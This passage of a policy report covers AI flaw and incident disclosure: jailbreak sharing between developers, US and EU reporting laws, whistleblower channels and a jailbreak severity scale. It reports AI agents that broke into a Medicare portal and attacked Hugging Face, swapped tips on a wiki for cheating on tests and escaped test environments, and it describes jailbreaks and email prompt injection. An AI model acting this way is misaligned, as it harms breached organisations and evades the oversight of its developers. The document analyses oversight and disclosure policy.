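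OpenAI could send Google a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, and Google could decide on its own to delay its next release. If the two agreed that neither would release a model until both had a fix, they might have a good safety reason, but they would also be agreeing to restrict what they sell. An intermediary could reduce the risk of such an agreement by sending each company the same warning and letting it make its own release decision. CERT/CC's practice of asking each vendor when its fix will be ready is compatible with this approach, as long as CERT/CC and the vendor discuss only the fix.

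Officials see little need for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, and thought the large companies wanted barriers to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, agreed that his company, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to work together, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

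Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the department and the FTC are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Neither a review nor the guidelines can stop a private party from suing, though a court may give either some weight.

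Only Congress can create an exemption. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their models. This is much narrower than an exemption for slowing development. NDTV Profit cited a person familiar with the matter as saying the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, which the Senate hadn't begun to debate by early November.

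### The 2015 Act and its expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose liability protections Gold Eagle relies on, already provides an antitrust exemption, but only for cybersecurity. Companies may exchange defensive measures and *cyber threat indicators*, such as signs of an attack or details of a security vulnerability. Receiving a warning doesn't create a new legal duty to act on it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that the Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws.

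These protections cover some AI flaws more clearly than others. If hidden instructions in an email make an assistant leak its user's files, a warning about the attack should qualify, because the attack compromises the confidentiality of data on a computer system. A warning about a jailbreak that produces weapons guidance may not qualify, because the Act defines security controls by their role in protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data, and the jailbreak may leave all three intact. Developers that share these jailbreaks may therefore depend on general antitrust principles and their own contracts.

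Companies can't be sure that the Act will remain in force. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension runs only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

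### The proposed AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security to share information on threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. It could therefore reach hospitals and power companies that use AI as well as the companies that build it. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that it has opened. Planning may be under way, but a finder or a small developer has nowhere to apply.

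Gold Eagle does some related work on ordinary software flaws. In November, the president's Super Intelligence Force also discussed national standards for AI developers' safety reports and cybersecurity sharing, according to CNA. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes another proposal, which would make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. That would give an AI-ISAC an obvious government partner, but someone would still have to set up the AI-ISAC.

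### Who doesn't get the warning

The Forum's members make many of the most widely used models, but a jailbreak can also work on other companies' models. Mistral and SpaceXAI weren't among the six members, although CERT/CC had warned both about two jailbreaks in 2025 (SpaceXAI was then covered by a notification sent to X). The Forum said in February that it would pilot exchanges with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

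In a small group, fewer companies can leak a jailbreak, and it is easier to spot members who receive warnings without sharing their own. But small developers may need the warnings most, because they have fewer people looking for flaws in their own models. They also have less to offer in return, so an exchange based on reciprocity tends to leave them out.

After a warning, developers that release their models' weights could test their next model for the vulnerability, and companies that host open models for customers could add a filter. Amazon and Microsoft host such models, so a warning shared within the Forum could protect some users of a model from a developer outside it, provided the host also checks that model for the vulnerability.

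Chinese developers are the hardest case. The Forum's members suspect several of them of copying, and China's 48-hour rule could oblige a company to report the flaw to the government. Both are good reasons not to send a Chinese company the full text of a weapons jailbreak. But CERT/CC gave DeepSeek the same seven weeks' notice as OpenAI in 2025, and American products built on Chinese models may share those models' weaknesses. A warning that described the type of attack but left out the working prompt would reveal less and still let the developer start testing.

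Outside finders are not part of the exchange either. If the imagined researcher reports her jailbreak to Anthropic, the Forum gives Anthropic a way to warn five competitors, but Anthropic does not have to use it, and she may never learn whether it did. She would still have to write to Mistral, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek herself, or ask CERT/CC to do it.

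## When must an AI failure be reported to the authorities, and how can employees report one?

The EU, California and New York now require developers of the most powerful AI models to notify an authority after certain serious incidents. Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws that resemble California's, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires suppliers of software products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Developers still choose what they tell one another through the Frontier Model Forum.

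The table compares four of these laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the reporting duties in the other three already apply.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
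| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The office may add detailed rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
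| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Response teams share reports with one another, but can delay this for security reasons | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, from December 2027 |

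### What counts as an incident

The AI Act's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. The Act defines a *serious incident* as one that leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

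*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives the Act's deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. Those numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Each period starts when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it would have to persuade the AI Office that it reports quickly enough.

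The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes a death or injury.
- A *catastrophic risk* materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
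- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

These thresholds are high. If a foreign spy copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company wouldn't have to report the theft to California unless someone died or was injured as a result.

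New York brought its law closer to California's before finalising it, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, says the two laws now share some key definitions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says reports go to the new financial services office instead of the attorney general. The penalties in the table come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

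The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, including installed software and any remote servers that software needs to work. It probably covers a coding assistant that runs on a laptop, but not a chatbot used only in a browser. If attackers were using hidden instructions in emails to steal files through an installed assistant, its supplier would have 24 hours to send a warning.

### Flaws that nobody has used

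Apart from California's provision on models that deceive their developers, none of the four laws requires a developer to file an incident report about a flaw that has caused no harm and that no attacker has exploited. If the imagined researcher tells a company about her weapons jailbreak, the company could fix it or leave it unfixed without notifying an incident office.

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring more. Its signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and must update it if they have good reason to think their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. Discovering a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons might require an update. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

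The AI Office can also demand information from developers. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests, including a set about the safety and security of developers' models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company can be fined for a misleading answer. But officials have to know roughly what to ask about, and they are unlikely to ask about a jailbreak known only to its finder and one developer.

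A developer also has no duty to report an incident it hasn't discovered. This is unavoidable, but it gives companies a reason not to look very hard. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts even later, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the wording quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). A company could therefore spend weeks deciding whether it has had an incident and still meet the deadline.

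The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses and minor incidents should be reported through voluntary channels, because officials who receive too many reports will overlook the serious ones. CVE's managers have found that the volume of reports is a problem. But most of the events of 2026 were near misses by these laws' standards, and voluntary disclosure of them was slow.

### Who sees a report, and who can file one

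The AI Office may share what it learns with national authorities, and with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential. In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't require them to warn other developers or the organisation harmed. It also has no rule like the one that keeps pilots' reports to NASA from being used in enforcement, so a developer's report could be used against it.

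The public will learn much less. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. In Europe, even the date of a report can be kept secret. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported its agents' misuse of a German wiki, but a spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met its deadline.

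Anyone may report a critical safety incident to California. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The EU's AI Act complaints tool is less useful to someone who finds a dangerous model, because complainants have to identify themselves and the tool doesn't cover complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer through a separate channel.

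The Cyber Resilience Act will let anyone report a flaw in a product voluntarily from December 2027. Until then, someone in Europe who finds a flaw can report it to the national coordinators set up under the NIS 2 Directive.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, as part of an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

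| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's digital intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
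| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 days to tell the victim. It said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The harm was therefore small, but for four weeks OpenAI knew that a government server was vulnerable and didn't tell the victim. The server stayed online for five more days after OpenAI's email arrived.

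None of the four laws would have required OpenAI to send that email. Nobody was hurt, so the breach was far below California's and New York's thresholds. The Cyber Resilience Act didn't apply because the portal wasn't OpenAI's product, and a report under the AI Act would have gone to Brussels. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic have both conceded that disclosing such incidents is currently voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help unless the law also covered this kind of event.

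Australia plans to change this. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a planned regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

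### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had detected the attack by itself, but it needed OpenAI to explain who had done it and how.

OpenAI told the Commission about the attack before making its role public, and Anthropic did the same with its own agents' break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The law may not have required these disclosures, though Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

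The Act's list of harms doesn't mention cyberattacks, which appear only in the voluntary Code. The Act also largely exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, even though a model can escape from its test environment during that period. By October the EU was investigating both companies, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers such escapes.

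Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, to swap answers and tips for cheating on tests. OpenAI filed a report on this incident, but it filed no formal report on another, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article also notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI may have judged both cases correctly, but developers shouldn't have to guess which incidents they must report.

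In California, the agents' attack on Hugging Face would be reportable only as deception of the developer. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' use of an unapproved message board was deception, whether the test was designed to provoke it, and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events.

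After the wiki story broke, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. It has since set its own timetable, under which incidents ready for disclosure should become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. This is an improvement, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and could drop the policy at any time.

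### Who should tell the victim?

Data breach laws usually put the duty to notify on the organisation whose systems were breached. That doesn't work if the organisation hasn't noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. An AI agent's developer has the logs and will often be the only party that knows what happened, so it should be required to tell the victim.

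The developer's main reason for waiting is that early information may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if officials expect a full analysis. Staged reports mostly solve this problem. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a short warning first and the details later, and SB 53 lets developers amend what they have filed. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is better to notify people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

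The notice also has to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs and described a "security vulnerability", much as an outside researcher who had found the same flaw would have done. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already exploited the flaw, and the agency at first rated the matter "low" in impact. Ministers would probably have heard sooner if OpenAI had copied in Australia's national cybersecurity authorities and called the event a breach.

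OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Few developers will have a trusted contact at that many organisations, so there is a good case for an intermediary that does. The developer should still notify victims directly, so that they don't have to wait for a third party to process the warning.

Australia's plan includes a time limit for telling affected parties and some protection from penalties for companies that report on time, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. This combination seems sensible, because a company that expects to be punished either way has less reason to search for old breaches, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a search.

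### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

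OpenAI set the terms, though. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR rely on developers for access, so they have to weigh how hard they can scrutinize developers without losing it.

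None of this shows that the investigators held back, and their report is far better than nothing, but the review couldn't establish whether similar things had happened at other times. The public learned about the wiki from Reuters less than two weeks later. Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

An investigator with a legal right to the logs wouldn't have to negotiate the scope of the investigation. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having that right, since it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are inadequate. SB 53 doesn't give California's emergency office the power to inspect a developer's systems.

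### How an employee can report

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, but that denial doesn't cover other executives. Either way, insiders knew about an incident that outsiders didn't, and some apparently thought it should be public.

An employee of a general-purpose AI model developer can report to the EU AI Office through its whistleblower tool, which is also open to contractors and others with a professional connection to the developer. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer officials' follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use that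 protection against an American employer.

SB 53 offers stronger protection in California, but to fewer people. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law.

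The second ground may be easier to use because a large developer has to follow its own published safety framework. An employee who sees managers ignoring the framework can report a violation without having to predict 50 deaths.

A developer may not retaliate against employees for making these reports or use a contract to block them. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

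Contractors and most other staff fall outside these rules. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a legal violation, but it helps less when something is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, a non-profit or an intermediary like CERT/CC.

An employee may want advice before reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, set up Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to independent experts without asking for names or confidential documents. Psst.org, another non-profit, lets people deposit information in an encrypted "digital safe", and its lawyers can check whether others have raised the same concern. A second witness makes an allegation more credible and makes it harder for the employer to work out who spoke.

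### Why an insider's report is different

The imagined researcher can prove her jailbreak by sharing the prompt. An employee who says her company hid an incident usually has to rely on logs, messages or memory, which nobody outside the company can reproduce. The AI Office or a court could demand the original logs and messages, but a reporting intermediary couldn't.

The employee's evidence may also contain trade secrets. US federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover disclosure to an AI expert at a non-profit, so an advice service has good reason not to ask for documents, or to have a lawyer receive them. Someone who found the problem using only the public product seldom faces this risk, unless they have signed a bounty programme's confidentiality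 agreement.

Employees also have more to lose from retaliation than outside researchers, who may lose their accounts. An employee could lose her salary, her career in a small industry and, if she is a foreigner, her right to stay in the country. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after they became public.

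Anonymity helps an outside finder more than an insider. Thousands of people could have found a jailbreak, but only a few employees may have seen a particular log, and the company will have a record of who opened it.

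## Who decides how serious a reported AI flaw is?

When someone reports a flaw to a developer or an authority, the developer usually judges how dangerous it is. In June 2026 the US government rejected a developer's judgement of its own product, Claude Fable 5. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### From release to recall and back

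On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public, and Anthropic added *classifiers*, filters of the kind it had tested in 2025, to keep it from helping hackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

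Anthropic knew at launch that the safeguards weren't perfect. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the model's documentation that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their prompt was reportedly just "fix this code" (Techzine, *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and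 he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, ran a script that sent the model a greeting every minute and got its first error at 9:59 pm.

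Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this "a fragile truce".

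Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the dispute still affects users.

### Where the accounts differ

Nobody disputes what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but people disagree about whether it mattered. Anthropic ran the same tests on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit code could do so, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

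Anthropic was describing what the technique had produced, while Sacks was describing what the model could do without its safeguards. To find out whether the technique unlocked those abilities, someone would have had to try it on harder problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, which may well be right, but Anthropic is not a neutral source.

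Anthropic's account also became less reassuring over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, mentions only that the technique identified minor, already known vulnerabilities. The exploit code first appears in the company's account of 30 June. Anthropic lists exploit development among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block, so they seem to have missed a case, even if the code was harmless.

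The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Sacks says the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he declined. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned at 1 pm on the Friday, gave the company 90 minutes and wouldn't explain the threat. The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the formal order instead. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei may have declined a request made at 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but said in the same statement that it had reviewed a written report it believed was the basis for the order, so it had more information than the complaint suggests.

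According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), it is unclear whether officials asked Amazon to test Fable 5 or the company did so on its own initiative. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Its warning deserves to be taken seriously because it could damage that investment, although Amazon also makes competing models. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

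The order may have had another reason. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion when the two discussed the jailbreak.

### What an independent assessment could have informed

Two outside parties looked at the evidence. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who later criticised Gold Eagle. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026), but it did choose her, and reading a report is a weaker check than testing the model. CAISI did test the model, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. Anthropic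 is the source for CAISI's verdict that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

A team that neither side had chosen, with the report and access to the models, could have informed several decisions:

- *Whether to single out Fable 5.* If Haiku 4.5 writes the same exploit code, withdrawing Fable 5 doesn't keep that code from anyone.
- *Whether to withdraw the model or wait for a fix.* This depends on whether the technique also works on harder and more dangerous tasks.
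- *Whether to include Mythos 5.* Only approved organisations had that version, and a way around Fable 5's safeguards reveals little about whether those organisations were trustworthy.
- *When to lift the controls.* The team could have measured how often the new classifier stopped the technique and how many legitimate requests it blocked.

The government might have issued the same order anyway. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. An assessment of one jailbreak wouldn't have settled either matter.

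CNAS accepts this limit. It wants a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on models across the industry and decide what to publish. The government would then choose its response. The technical steps are sensible, but an agency that reportedly wanted the model restricted before anyone reported the jailbreak would struggle to convince developers that it was neutral.

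Some process of this kind is necessary because no developer can meet a standard of zero jailbreaks. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that, in the same month, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible prompt. If a government acted whenever a jailbreak existed, it would have to act against every model, so it needs a way to tell which jailbreaks are serious.

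### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work, or makes experts much faster, with severe consequences |
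| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack takes once someone has the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

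The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack that any tutorial would teach is CJS-0.

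Two rules can override the arithmetic. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and records CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is easy to use and widely known. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include an output that is dangerous on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. The minimum makes it harder for a developer to bargain down an embarrassing result, though the developer can still dispute the score on each axis.

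A jailbreak scores zero on the fourth axis, discoverability, while a trusted finder keeps it secret, and this lowers its severity level. The lower level fairly describes the immediate risk. But a developer could cite it as a reason to postpone the repair, and the score would be wrong as soon as someone else found the same technique.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, the software flaw that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model reveal the flaw in December 2021, when, in Anthropic's scenario, no other tool could find it, capability gain would have been high. If the jailbreak revealed nothing else, it would have scored zero for breadth, but the assessor could still have raised the level because the output was a hidden, critical flaw in widely used software. The same output today would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because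 every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

This moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix next, but it can produce odd results. If a competitor releases a powerful hacking model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model score as less severe, even though attackers are better off than before. Every score should therefore carry a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

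### What software's scoring system got wrong

The closest equivalent for ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Beraud (2024) notes that NIST gave Log4Shell a 10. The score has not changed, although scanners now find the flaw easily. CVSS measures what an attacker could do with a flaw on a system that still has it, whereas CJS measures how much a jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do.

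CVSS gave vendors and their customers a common way to describe how serious a flaw is, but many organisations also used it to decide which flaws to repair first. It works badly for that purpose because a severe flaw that nobody exploits can usually wait. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing them at random. A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and CISA has told federal agencies to stop setting repair deadlines by CVSS.

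CJS partly avoids this mistake because two of its axes concern how soon an attack is likely. But it doesn't account for where the model is running. As Resilient Cyber notes, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS left that kind of adjustment to each organisation, and most never made it.

### Would two assessors give the same score?

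Anthropic's draft offers no evidence on this, and the record of CVSS isn't encouraging. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. These were ordinary software flaws, which have had a detailed public scoring guide for years.

The zero rule could make disagreements about jailbreaks larger. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon technique seems to add nothing to what other models offer, so it would be CJS-0. An official who thought Fable 5's exploit code was slightly better than Haiku's might give it one point for capability gain and then score the other axes. A prompt as simple as "fix this code" is easy to use and easy to find, so it could score highly on both. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could then change the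 result by more than one level.

Finding out how often this happens would take little work. Several teams could independently score the same 20 or 30 jailbreaks and publish how often they chose the same level. Until someone does this, a CJS level is best treated as one team's opinion in a standard format.

### Jailbreaks the scale doesn't cover

The scale applies only to cyberattacks. It has no level for the imagined researcher's weapons jailbreak or for a coding agent that publishes private screenshots without being attacked. Extending it to biology would take more than new examples. An assessor can check a hacking claim by running the code on a test machine, but should not grow a virus to check whether a chatbot's instructions work.

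Other proposals are broader. CNAS would judge any jailbreak by how many subjects it works on, how dangerous its output is and how many people could reproduce it. CNAS also asks whether the jailbreak survives a long conversation or an automated task, which has no axis of its own in CJS. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla started, publishes a formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

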